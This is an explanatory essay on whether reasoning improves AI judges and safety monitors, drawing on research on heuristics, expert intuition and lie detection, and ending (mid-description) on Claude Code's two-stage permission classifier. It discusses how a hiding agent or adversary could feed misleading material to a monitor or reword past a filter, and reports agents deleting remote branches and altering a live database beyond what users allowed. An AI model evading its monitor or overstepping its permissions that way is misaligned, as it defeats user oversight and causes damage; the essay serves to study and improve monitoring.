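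Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was mostly unaffected by the irrelevant statements, and with the code it did better when given a larger reasoning budget. In their reasoning, models turned to the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details.

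DeepSeek-R1's accuracy appeared to fall the most. With five irrelevant statements, it was right 70% of the time in the shortest of five attempts at each question and 30% in the longest. Length may not have caused the errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more. R1's accuracy did not drop this way when the researchers set its reasoning budget. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence that length causes errors, since its accuracy also fell when they set the budget.

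The researchers found no comparable loss on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the problem depends on what else is in the prompt. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning moved them from sensible assumptions towards features that sounded relevant but were not. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that, with clean prompts, longer reasoning chains were associated with higher accuracy on some benchmarks and lower accuracy on others. When prompts contained misleading material, longer chains were associated with lower accuracy for every model and benchmark tested. The study also sorted attempts by length, so it has the same weakness as the R1 result.

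### From answering questions to judging

Of the six psychological tasks, the grammar task is closest to safety filtering. Both require a yes-or-no judgment about whether a text belongs to a category, and a filter trained on labelled cases learns that category from examples, as the models did in the grammar task. The losses in the grammar task are therefore consistent with the weak results for reasoning in safety detection. But a filter may also have a written policy to apply, whereas the models did not have the rules of the grammar. This could explain why NVIDIA's trained filter gained most from reasoning when it had to follow an unfamiliar policy.

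None of these question-answering studies can show what happens to recall at a strict false positive rate, because they only count right answers.

The results on distraction should matter for monitors, which read long records that are mostly irrelevant to the verdict. However, Apollo Research's judges of coding sessions did better when they wrote out an analysis. Those judges had a rubric and a procedure to follow, and the irrelevant material they read came from ordinary work, whereas Gema and colleagues chose theirs to mislead. An agent trying to hide something could also add misleading material, so long reasoning might be less reliable against such an agent than in tests on ordinary sessions.

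Judges also differ from most question-answering models because they see the candidate answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Models often worked backwards from the listed options to justify one, and they were less swayed by wrong options when they had to reason first and then match their conclusion to the options. A similar approach had earlier helped GPT-4 grade mathematics. On the questions about beliefs and intentions, moderate reasoning worked best, and models tended to fail when they reasoned for long.

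*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested judgement directly by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B to assess how far to trust sources of information. With thinking on or off, all four responded to whether a source's methods sounded rigorous, but gave about as much credit to dubious numbers as to plausible ones. Thinking changed how strongly presentation affected some of the models, but switching it on or off would not have fixed their failure to discount dubious numbers.

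## Guessing which city is larger: simple rules against fuller analysis

Reasoning usually brings more considerations into a judgement. Research on heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information, has found many cases where the extra considerations don't improve the judgement. The standard task is to guess which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The guess is based only on cues, facts loosely related to size, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division.

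Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a rule for this task called take-the-best. The rule ranks cues by their validity:

validity = pairs in which the cue points to the larger city / pairs in which the cue points to either city

A cue points to a city when that city has the feature and the other does not. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the football cue has a validity of 0.87. The rule then works in four steps:

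1. If you have heard of only one of the two cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, look at the most valid cue.
3. If one city has the feature and the other does not, or is not known to have it, choose the city with the feature and stop.
4. Otherwise, go to the next cue. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

Dortmund and Düsseldorf are the same on five of the nine cues that Gigerenzer and Goldstein used. These are the other four.

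| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football team in the top division | 0.87 | yes | no |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| One-letter code on licence plates | 0.75 | no | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | yes | no |

Take-the-best first checks the two cues with a higher validity than football. They don't distinguish the cities, because neither was the national capital and both had hosted an exposition, so the rule moves on to football, chooses Dortmund and stops. A weighted sum adds up the validities of all the features each city has. On the four cues that differ, Dortmund gets 0.87 + 0.56 = 1.43 and Düsseldorf gets 0.77 + 0.75 = 1.52, so the weighted sum chooses Düsseldorf. Dortmund was slightly larger, with 599,055 inhabitants to Düsseldorf's 575,794.

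One pair is weak evidence for either method, and both wrongly choose Dortmund over Essen, which was larger. But the example shows an unusual feature of take-the-best. Once a cue has separated the cities, no combination of less valid cues can change the choice.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with varying knowledge of the cities and had them judge all 3,403 pairs. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time on average, the same as the weighted sum. Multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit the known data, was right 65.7% of the time. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 facts per pair, while the other methods used all 20. However, regression's weights came from the populations of the same cities it was tested on. The test therefore showed how well each method summarised known cities, but not how well it would predict new ones.

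### Known data and new data

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) tested prediction with 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, mammal sleep and dropout rates at Chicago high schools. Each method learned from one part of a data set and then made choices about another part. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the averages in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*.

| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
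|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Cues checked in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| All cues, equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best and equal weights lost four each. Regression had overfitted, meaning it had adjusted its weights partly to accidents of the sample. Researchers call it a less-is-more effect when using less information gives better answers, even if the extra information is freely available. The effect here was modest, with take-the-best scoring three points higher than regression on new data. The order of the cues mattered more, since checking them in random order scored six points lower than take-the-best.

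Equal weights were already known to work well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) described an attempt to predict how psychology professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the later ratings, although only 23 students could be used for that comparison. Regression on the students' test scores, grades and previous college reached a correlation of 0.38 on new data. Putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them reached 0.48.

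With enough data, regression can beat equal weights. Dawes estimated that it needs at least 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do so on new data. Two of his other examples fit this estimate well. In predicting the grades of 90 students from 10 predictors, equal weights scored 0.60 and regression 0.57. In telling psychosis from neurosis in 861 psychiatric patients, using 11 scores from a personality test, regression scored 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. Clinical psychologists averaged 0.28 on the same task.

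Equal weights can work because roughly correct weights are usually enough. If two cues are uncorrelated, a total that gives the first cue double weight has a correlation of 0.80 with a total that gives the second cue double weight. Choosing relevant cues and knowing which way each one points matter much more. Dawes's equal weighting also simplifies differently from take-the-best, because it still uses every cue and ignores only differences in their importance.

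### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain less-is-more effects by splitting a method's average error on new cases into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

If a method learns separately from many samples of the same size, its bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

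Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a flexible method has no bias but a variance of 9. Leaving out noise, which is the same for both, the simple rule's error is 2² + 1 = 5 and the flexible method's is 9. With four times as much data, the variances might fall to 0.25 and 2.25. The simple rule's error is then 4.25, because more data doesn't reduce its bias, and the flexible method's is lower, at 2.25.

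Gigerenzer and Brighton use London's daily temperatures in 2000 to demonstrate the problem. They drew samples of 30 days and fitted curves of increasing flexibility to them. The most flexible curves matched the sampled temperatures best, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the temperatures on other days, because the flexible curves had fitted the weather on particular days as well as the change of seasons.

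Take-the-best keeps its variance low by ignoring the overlap between cues. If most state capitals also have a university, for example, the university cue may add little once the rule has checked for a state capital. A more careful version would recalculate each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. This version fits known data better but often predicts new data less well, because each recalculation relies on fewer pairs.

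The simpler version does not always do better. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two versions in two artificial environments. Take-the-best did better in the one where all the cues were strongly related to the outcome, and worse in the one where the cues were unrelated to each other. Almost all the differences came from variance, and take-the-best had no bias in the environment where it did worse. It is therefore hard to tell in advance whether ignoring the overlap between cues will help.

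### Handball players' first ideas

The city task supplies both options, but people making real decisions often have to think of their own. *Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) studied this with experienced handball players, who watched filmed attacks and said what the player with the ball should do. The players gave their first idea, then listed others and chose the best. The first options were better on average than the later ones. Johnson and Raab's explanation is that experienced players think of good options early, so they can do well by taking one of the first and stopping there.

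Looking for more ideas isn't necessarily harmful just because the later ones are worse. A player who lists three poor alternatives and then keeps a good first idea loses only time. Further thought harms a player or an AI judge if it makes more answers worse than it makes better.

*When to blink and when to think*, a later study of 54 players, found that those who preferred intuitive decisions made faster and better choices than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also the most intuitive, so skill may explain both the preference and the better choices. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite similar results for golf, where experts putted better when they had only three seconds, but novices did not. These findings are about people with a lot of practice, so they give little reason to trust a beginner's first idea.

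### Knowing less about cities

The most disputed part of take-the-best is its first step, choosing the only city you have heard of, known on its own as the recognition heuristic. In a pilot study, 26 students in Chicago had heard of the larger city in about 80% of the pairs in which they knew only one. This can make ignorance useful. Suppose someone has heard of half the cities and is right with probability b when they know both. They know exactly one city in about half of all pairs, neither in a quarter and both in a quarter, so

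accuracy = ½ × 0.80 + ¼ × 0.50 + ¼ × b = 0.525 + 0.25b

Someone who has heard of every city can never use recognition and is right with probability b. Someone who has heard of only half of them does better if b is below 0.70. If b is 0.60, for example, they are right 67.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the person who has heard of them all. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that American and German students each did slightly better on the other country's cities than on their own.

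The calculation is sound, but psychologists disagree about whether people ignore everything else they know. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that individuals chose the recognised city in about 90% to 100% of cases, even after learning facts that suggested it was smaller. Critics reply that these choices do not prove recognition was the only reason. People usually know something else about a city they have heard of, and that knowledge often suggests it is large.

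Recognition also affected the first comparison between the methods. Two weighted methods that counted missing features against a city were right only about 62% of the time. They sometimes chose a city the simulated person had never heard of because the known city lacked so many features. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these methods follow the recognition rule, they matched take-the-best. Take-the-best's advantage over them therefore came from the recognition rule, not from stopping at one cue.

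### Ignoring information or giving it less weight

A broader objection is that simple rules succeed only when they come close to what a full analysis recommends. *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way* made this argument soon after Gigerenzer and Goldstein's paper appeared. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) turned it into a mathematical result. In Bayesian inference, a person starts with a belief about what is likely, called a prior, and adjusts it as data arrive. The stronger the prior, the less the data change it.

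Parpart and colleagues start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

error on known cases + θ × sum of the squared weights

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ means a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero. Parpart and colleagues also assume that we know which way each cue points. As θ grows without limit, the weights shrink towards zero and become equal to one another. In an invented example, weights of 0.9 and 0.3 might become 0.0010 and 0.0009. A choice between two cities depends only on which has the larger total, so the overall size of the weights does not matter, and the method becomes equal weights. With a different prior, which reduces the influence of overlap between cues, the same procedure leads to take-the-best.

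Ordinary regression and the simple rules are therefore two ends of a scale. When Parpart and colleagues tested methods along the scale on the same 20 data sets, the most accurate method was always between the two ends, whether it had learned from 10 comparisons or 115. That method used all the information but gave the data less influence than ordinary regression does.

Ordinary regression even beat equal weights when the researchers specified for both methods whether each cue was a good or bad sign. When the methods had to estimate this from the data, the simple rules regained their advantage. Regression seems to have lost partly because, with little data, it sometimes treated a good sign as a bad one. In predicting house prices, take-the-best beat regression with 20 comparisons to learn from but lost with 100.

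This is strong evidence against the idea that discarding information is best in itself, but weaker evidence that people should give up simple rules. The best strength for the prior was found from the test results, whereas someone making a decision has to set it beforehand, perhaps from very few cases. The training and test comparisons also involved the same objects in different pairs, which probably favoured methods that learn more from the data. On the other hand, the original tests had reduced every measurement to above or below the median, which removed detail that a fuller analysis could have used.

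### Is a fast verdict a simple rule?

Turning off an AI judge's reasoning removes only the written steps. The judge still processes the whole text and can combine thousands of learned associations, whereas take-the-best saves effort by leaving facts out. The difference between a judge's fast verdict and its chain of thought is therefore not the same as the difference between a heuristic and a fuller analysis. The simple word-counting detectors that beat some language-model monitors are much closer to heuristics.

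In some cases, the verdict reached by reasoning looks more like the simple rule than the immediate verdict does. On the hidden-grammar task, GPT-4o apparently used more of the information in the examples when it answered immediately, whereas when it reasoned first, it once rejected a valid string because of a single rule about length. A written reason can decide a verdict by itself, as the first useful cue does in take-the-best, but GPT-4o had not checked that its reason was a valid cue.

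The explanation based on variance does not directly apply to AI judges either. Regression overfits because it estimates its weights from a small sample. A judge has finished training before it receives a case, and turning reasoning on does not change what it has learned. Its verdicts vary between runs, but averaging them reduces that variation without dropping any information.

The comparison works better when reasoning leads a judge to overweight a minor point. For example, a missing detail about tuning forks helped change a correct verdict, and DeepSeek-R1 gave too much weight to minor translation faults. Both points were at least loosely relevant, like a weak cue about a city, but the verdicts would have been better if the judges had ignored them or given them less weight.

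Parpart and colleagues' result suggests trying less weight first. Chegini and colleagues did something similar when they averaged fast and reasoned scores, which helped in hallucination detection but did little in safety detection. A developer with enough labelled cases could choose the weight instead of fixing it at one half:

combined score = w × reasoned score + (1 − w) × fast score

A weight of zero would mean that reasoning adds nothing for that task, and the developer could turn it off. With few labelled cases, though, the estimate of w would have the same variance problem as regression weights, and setting w to one half might be safer.

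The comparison fails where the judge has to work out the facts first. Take-the-best starts with cue values that are already known or easy to recall, so the heuristics experiments provide little evidence about the work of finding them. In the mathematics problem about factors of 7, the decisive cue was which answer had the right count, and the judge learned this only by counting. Apollo Research's judges made larger errors about exposed passwords and personal data when they could not write out their analysis. One leaked password may be enough to decide the verdict, but the judge still has to find it in a long session.

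The city task also differs from monitoring under a strict limit on false alarms, since every question has two options and one correct answer. A medical rule that Todd and Gigerenzer describe is closer to that kind of monitoring. It sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three questions. Low blood pressure means high risk. Otherwise, a patient of 62 or younger is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if their heart is beating too fast. The rule was more accurate than some complex statistical methods, but it puts every patient into one of four groups, so a hospital that wanted fewer false alarms could not raise the threshold slightly. An operator has the same problem when a monitor's scores are bunched at the top.

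Dawes's work suggests that a developer could have a judge rate the accuracy, completeness and clarity of an answer separately, and then add up the ratings with fixed weights instead of asking for an overall grade. He describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did, which suggests that the doctors had noticed useful things but combined them badly.

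Combining ratings into one score would suit qualities that can make up for one another, such as clarity and completeness. It would work badly for checking a coding agent for leaked passwords, because a high rating for tidy code could offset a serious breach. A rule like take-the-best is safer for that task if it checks for the breach first, because nothing checked later can outweigh it.

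## When fast expert judgement can be trusted

A simple rule is fast because it leaves information out, whereas experienced people can be fast because they recognise the situation. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years working out when this kind of judgement deserves trust. Kahneman had built his career on studying the errors of intuition and Klein on studying its successes. Both expected to disagree, but they gave a joint answer in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009).

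### Fire commanders, nurses and stock pickers

Klein belongs to a tradition called naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people at work. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied how fire commanders choose what to do when they have no time to compare options. Commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two that the researchers had expected them to compare. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If they saw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and if they couldn't easily fix the problem, they moved on to the next most plausible action.

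Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. The first step is quick recognition and the second is a deliberate check of a single option, so even these commanders did not simply act on a first impression.

The other well-known case comes from intensive care units for newborn babies. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them in detail about specific incidents and listed the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis for a training course.

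Kahneman's research tradition, heuristics and biases, began with studies of much less impressive experts. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information. A 2000 review of 136 such comparisons was more favorable to the experts. The formula did better in 63, the experts did better in eight, and neither did better in the other 65.

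One of the studies that Kahneman and Klein describe shows that part of the loss comes from inconsistent judgement. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose psychiatric patients from their scores on a personality test, and built a statistical model of each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models had no information that the clinicians lacked, so their advantage must have come from weighing the scores the same way every time.

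### Two conditions, and why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Recognition can be reliable only under two conditions:

1. The environment contains valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could notice and what happens next.
2. The person has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

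A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Picking stocks fails the first condition because if public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. A trader can therefore practise for decades without finding a cue that lasts. Cues can still be valid without making the outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands but does better than weaker players in the long run.

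People can feel confident even when the two conditions don't both hold, because confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, and several weak clues that repeat each other fit together very well. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still had the feeling of insight. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning it.

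They also warn that an expert can be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Both experts and the people who rely on them find it hard to see where the experts' skill ends.

Practice can even teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". One of his examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A "kind" environment provides accurate feedback. Hogarth's example, cited in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), is weather forecasting.

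Hogarth and two colleagues later defined the terms more exactly, in an abstract quoted in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019). An environment is kind if the setting in which people learn closely matches the setting in which they use what they learned, and wicked if it doesn't. This definition covers more than misleading feedback, since even a good education can leave people unprepared if they then work in a different setting.

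### More time for a chess move

Chess meets both conditions about as well as any activity can. It has fixed rules and clear results, and Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Chess is therefore one of the activities where experts are most likely to be better off not deliberating.

Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, gave chess players problems with a clear best move. They used a chess program to compare the move each player first preferred with the one chosen after more thought. Experts and weaker players both improved significantly, on easy and hard problems alike. More thought may therefore improve even an expert's very good first idea.

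Records of real chess games seem to show the opposite. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) studied more than 80,000 moves by players of about grandmaster strength. The researchers left out the first fifteen moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and compared the rest with a chess program's choices. The quicker moves were better, even after allowing for the complexity of the position and the time left on the clock. Their later paper, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026), added faster forms of the game. Silicon Canals reports that the pattern held there too, across more than 215,000 moves in total.

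But players decide for themselves when to stop thinking, and they think longest when no good move has occurred to them. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a player finds the best move in 80% of easy positions after one minute and 85% after five, and in 40% of hard positions after one minute and 55% after five. More time helps with both. If nine in ten of the quick moves come from easy positions and nine in ten of the slow ones from hard positions, then

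quick moves: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

slow moves: 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 55% = 58%

The slow moves look 18 points worse even though thinking longer did no harm. The researchers' controls remove some of this effect, but they don't capture how hard a position felt to a particular player. The researchers also found that when players spent the same time on a move, those with more time left chose better moves. It is similarly unclear whether longer reasoning caused the errors in DeepSeek-R1's longest chains of thought.

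Whether extra time helps may depend on skill. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), time pressure lowered the quality of moves by good chess players but not by the strongest group, who were mostly grandmasters. The study had only 34 players in three groups, so it could easily have missed a modest drop in the strongest group's play.

*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 92 mostly weaker players. Each had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others and four minutes to settle on the best. Their first ideas were not significantly better than their later ones, unlike those of the stronger players in the original study. The averages suggest that players chose better moves without time pressure, although Raab and colleagues write that intuitive choices were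 no worse than deliberate ones. The expert rating of the chosen move averaged 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it, and a chess program also rated the moves made without time pressure higher.

A strong first idea can also make a skilled judge miss something important. *Inflexibility of experts*, a set of experiments from 2008, used chess problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. When the familiar solution was present, experts did about as well as players three standard deviations below them in skill, because they often stopped at the solution they knew. The best players were the least affected, so expertise reduces this error but doesn't always prevent it.

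### Quick diagnoses

Doctors who diagnose quickly are right more often. In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) had 75 medical graduates diagnose 25 written cases. The correlation between time taken and accuracy was −0.54, and it was negative in 23 of the cases. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for exam scores. This is good evidence against the common assumption that quick diagnoses cause most errors. It doesn't show that hurrying would help, because a graduate who had seen the disease before would be both quicker and more accurate. Experience with the diagnosis was associated with better accuracy in 19 of the cases.

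Correct diagnoses were also faster than wrong ones when researchers compared each doctor's cases with one another. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) tried to mislead 117 hospital doctors in training by first showing them cases that brought the wrong disease to mind, but this had no significant effect. The doctors took an average of 115 seconds to reach correct diagnoses and 129 seconds to reach wrong ones.

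To measure the effect of deliberation, researchers have to assign people to deliberate or not. *Comparing diagnostic performance and the utility of clinical vignette-based assessment* describes a randomised experiment with 393 students, trainees and senior clinicians. Half gave their first impression, and the other half went through a guided search for the diagnosis. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the guided search had little benefit on average and did no detectable harm.

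Overall, the evidence does not support the more ambitious claim that doctors do better if something distracts them before they decide, as people choosing cars supposedly did. In a 2010 experiment by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues, the more expert participants diagnosed better after conscious thought than after distraction. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) combined all the available medical experiments and found no significant benefit from distraction. Most of the individual results favoured the conclusion that distraction makes no difference.

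The case for intuition is strongest for judgements that are hard to break into steps. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) describes two laboratory studies, one on basketball and one on telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. Relative to analysis, intuition worked better for people who knew the subject well than for those who did not. This fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition and resembles the pattern in verbal overshadowing.

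### Can people sense a lie?

Detecting lies is the human task closest to monitoring, because the observer has to decide from someone's words and behaviour whether they are hiding something. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Unconscious Mind Can Detect a Liar*, people in ordinary experiments are right about 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% they would get by guessing.

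Justin Albrechtsen and two colleagues argued in 2009 that people would detect deception better by relying on intuition. Albrechtsen's thesis, *Are intuitive responses more accurate at detecting deception than deliberative responses?*, describes their two experiments. In the first, some participants watched a three-minute statement and others saw only three five-second clips from it. In the second, participants either did another task while watching, just watched, or had to give reasons for their verdict. Those pushed towards intuition were more accurate in both. The second experiment is an unusually close human counterpart to an AI judge with reasoning turned on, because one group had to give reasons.

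*Can the unconscious boost lie detection accuracy?* (Street and Vadillo, 2016) disputes this interpretation. It argues that short clips direct attention to how people look and move, because there is little speech to follow. This improves accuracy if the liars in a set of videos happen to move differently from the truth-tellers, and reduces it if they don't. Neither result requires a special unconscious ability. A later paper, *The impact of thin(ner) slicing on deception detection*, tested 262 people on six clip lengths and the full recordings, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

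The evidence that distraction helps people detect lies has not held up either. *Unconscious processes improve lie detection* (2013) reported five experiments in which people detected lies much better when something kept them from deliberating. Moi and Shanks (2015), in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, used a similar procedure with 226 people in two experiments. Each person judged eight videos immediately, after conscious thought or after a distracting task, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

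Street and Vadillo also examine experiments in which observers rate something other than lying, such as whether the speaker seems to be thinking hard, and the researcher uses the ratings to infer whether the speaker is lying. In about 80% of the studies in one review, this was less accurate than asking observers directly. It worked when the researcher had picked a useful cue, and people who judged lies consciously also improved when told to look for such a cue. Written rubrics may have helped the small Qwen3 judges on safety pairs for much the same reason.

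The debate over unconscious lie detection is not quite settled. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* points out that people who consciously try to spot lies often rely on false signs, such as looking away or fidgeting. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, a reply to the sceptics, argues that indirect questions and distraction are different methods, so evidence against one is not evidence against both. That is fair, but other researchers still need to replicate a benefit for each method. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical*, concludes that disciplined, effortful thought detects lies better than intuition does.

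Kahneman and Klein's conditions explain why intuition is of little use in detecting lies. The outward signs of lying are weak, and people rarely find out who lied to them. Even police officers get little useful feedback. In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, a 2005 study by Saul Kassin and colleagues, officers and students judged ten confessions by prison inmates, half of which were invented. The officers were more confident than the students but generally less accurate. Geven and colleagues (2020) give the overall accuracy as 53.9%, which was not significantly better than chance.

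The officers also tended to believe the confessions. When the researchers told participants in a second experiment that half the confessions were false, this tendency disappeared, but accuracy did not improve. In monitoring terms, the officers moved their threshold without getting better at ranking the cases.

### Two questions about a fast verdict

An operator can turn the two conditions into questions about an AI judge with reasoning off:

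1. Are the cues for this kind of case stable?
2. Did the model train on labelled cases like this one, and has anyone checked its fast verdicts on others?

The answers apply to a kind of case rather than to a whole model, because a judge, like an auditor, can be skilled at some parts of its job and not others. A filter may immediately recognise a blunt request for help with card fraud but miss the same request inside a short story. Its judgement of blunt requests may well pass both tests. Its judgement of stories may not, because it may have had few examples to learn from and the writer can change the story at will.

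The Apple experiment offers some support for asking the second question. Training on labelled safety cases improved Llama-3-8B's fast verdicts, but the model still missed most harmful texts at the strict limit. A judge's results therefore still need to be measured, even after practice on the right kind of case.

The first condition can fail with new kinds of cases, because a cue that predicted harm in the old cases may not predict it in the new ones. The word-counting detector in Ivanova and colleagues' experiments did much worse on unfamiliar types of questions. Only one of the two HACKTRACE detectors that use the agent's hidden states worked well on a different set of coding problems. A language model may do better because it has been trained on far more varied text than these simpler detectors, but only a test on the new cases can show whether it does.

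An adversary creates a harder problem because the cues change in response to the monitor. Weather forecasters don't face this, but fraudsters change their wording once they learn what gets blocked. Patterns in share prices disappear in a similar way when traders act on them.

The invented shop monitor from the opening section shows how hard this is to notice. At its strict threshold, it flagged 80 of the 100 harmful messages and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Suppose fraudsters rewrite their messages so that the monitor catches only 10 of the 100. Recall falls from 80% to 10%, but the false positive rate stays at 1% because ordinary customers haven't changed how they write. Staff now receive 109 flags instead of 179. They would receive about the same number if the monitor still caught 80% of harmful messages and the number of those messages had dropped from 100 to 12.

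Some cues are harder to fake than others. A coding agent can describe its work however it likes, but it can't delete a database without taking an action that does so. Operators can therefore ask whether an adversary could change a cue and still achieve the same goal. A fast verdict based on tone or vocabulary will be easy to defeat. One based on the harmful action itself should stay reliable for longer, although an agent can disguise commands too.

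If the answer to either question is no, there is reason to distrust the fast verdict, but reasoning may not do better. Reasoning helped NVIDIA's filter apply unfamiliar policies, but extra thinking lowered the F1 score of every model that Le and colleagues tested on prompt attacks. Careful thought doesn't always help people either, since it can't find a reliable sign of lying where none exists.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

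Unlike a nurse, who keeps learning on the job, a deployed judge usually doesn't learn from its mistakes until someone retrains it, and the feedback it then receives may be wicked in Hogarth's sense. If staff label only the messages that a monitor flags, a new version trained on those labels will learn to raise fewer false alarms, but it will see no examples of the harm that the old version missed. If the labels come from other AI models, the judge may learn to repeat their mistakes.

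Experts can also sometimes notice that a case is strange. Kahneman and Klein describe doctors who realise that a patient fits no familiar pattern and start a deliberate search for the cause. An AI judge's score doesn't separately measure how unfamiliar a text is, and it can be close to 0 or 1 for a text unlike anything in training. A middling score may mean that the text is unfamiliar, or just that it is a borderline example of a familiar kind. Reasoning may make the score even harder to interpret, since a chain of thought often leaves the judge certain even when it is wrong.

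In other ways, a fast verdict is more like Goldberg's statistical models than his clinicians. With reasoning off, a judge normally gives the same text almost the same score each time, while different chains of thought can lead to different verdicts. But this consistency is limited. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, swapping two answers often reversed the immediate verdict, whereas a formula that adds up test scores gives the same total in any order.

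An operator can test an AI judge directly, which is the biggest practical difference from a human expert. A nurse can't be tested on ten thousand sick babies in an afternoon, so Kahneman and Klein have to infer skill from the environment and from years of practice. An operator with ten thousand labelled messages can run the judge on them, with reasoning on and off, and measure recall at the false positive rate the job allows. The same run shows whether the scores are well calibrated. The result holds only for messages like those in the test, so the first question is still the harder one to answer.

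## A two-stage permission check in Claude Code

Anthropic has published something close to this test for Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, the agent asked the user before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests. People who approve requests that often tend to stop paying attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a monitor that Anthropic calls the classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives error rates for a fast verdict alone and for one followed by reasoning.

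The classifier is mainly meant to catch what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help goes a step further than the user allowed. In one past incident logged by Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a remote server. In another, an agent tried to alter a live database. Such behaviour is hard to spot because it looks like sensible problem-solving.

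### How the check works

Most actions never reach the classifier, and most of those that do get only a one-word verdict:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, along with any that the user has approved in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, the classifier answers yes or no to blocking the action, without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is no, the action runs.
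4. If the answer is yes, the same model reads the same prompt again with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. This second verdict decides.

Only the last instruction changes, so the model can reuse nearly all its processing of the prompt. The main extra computation is generating the chain of thought.

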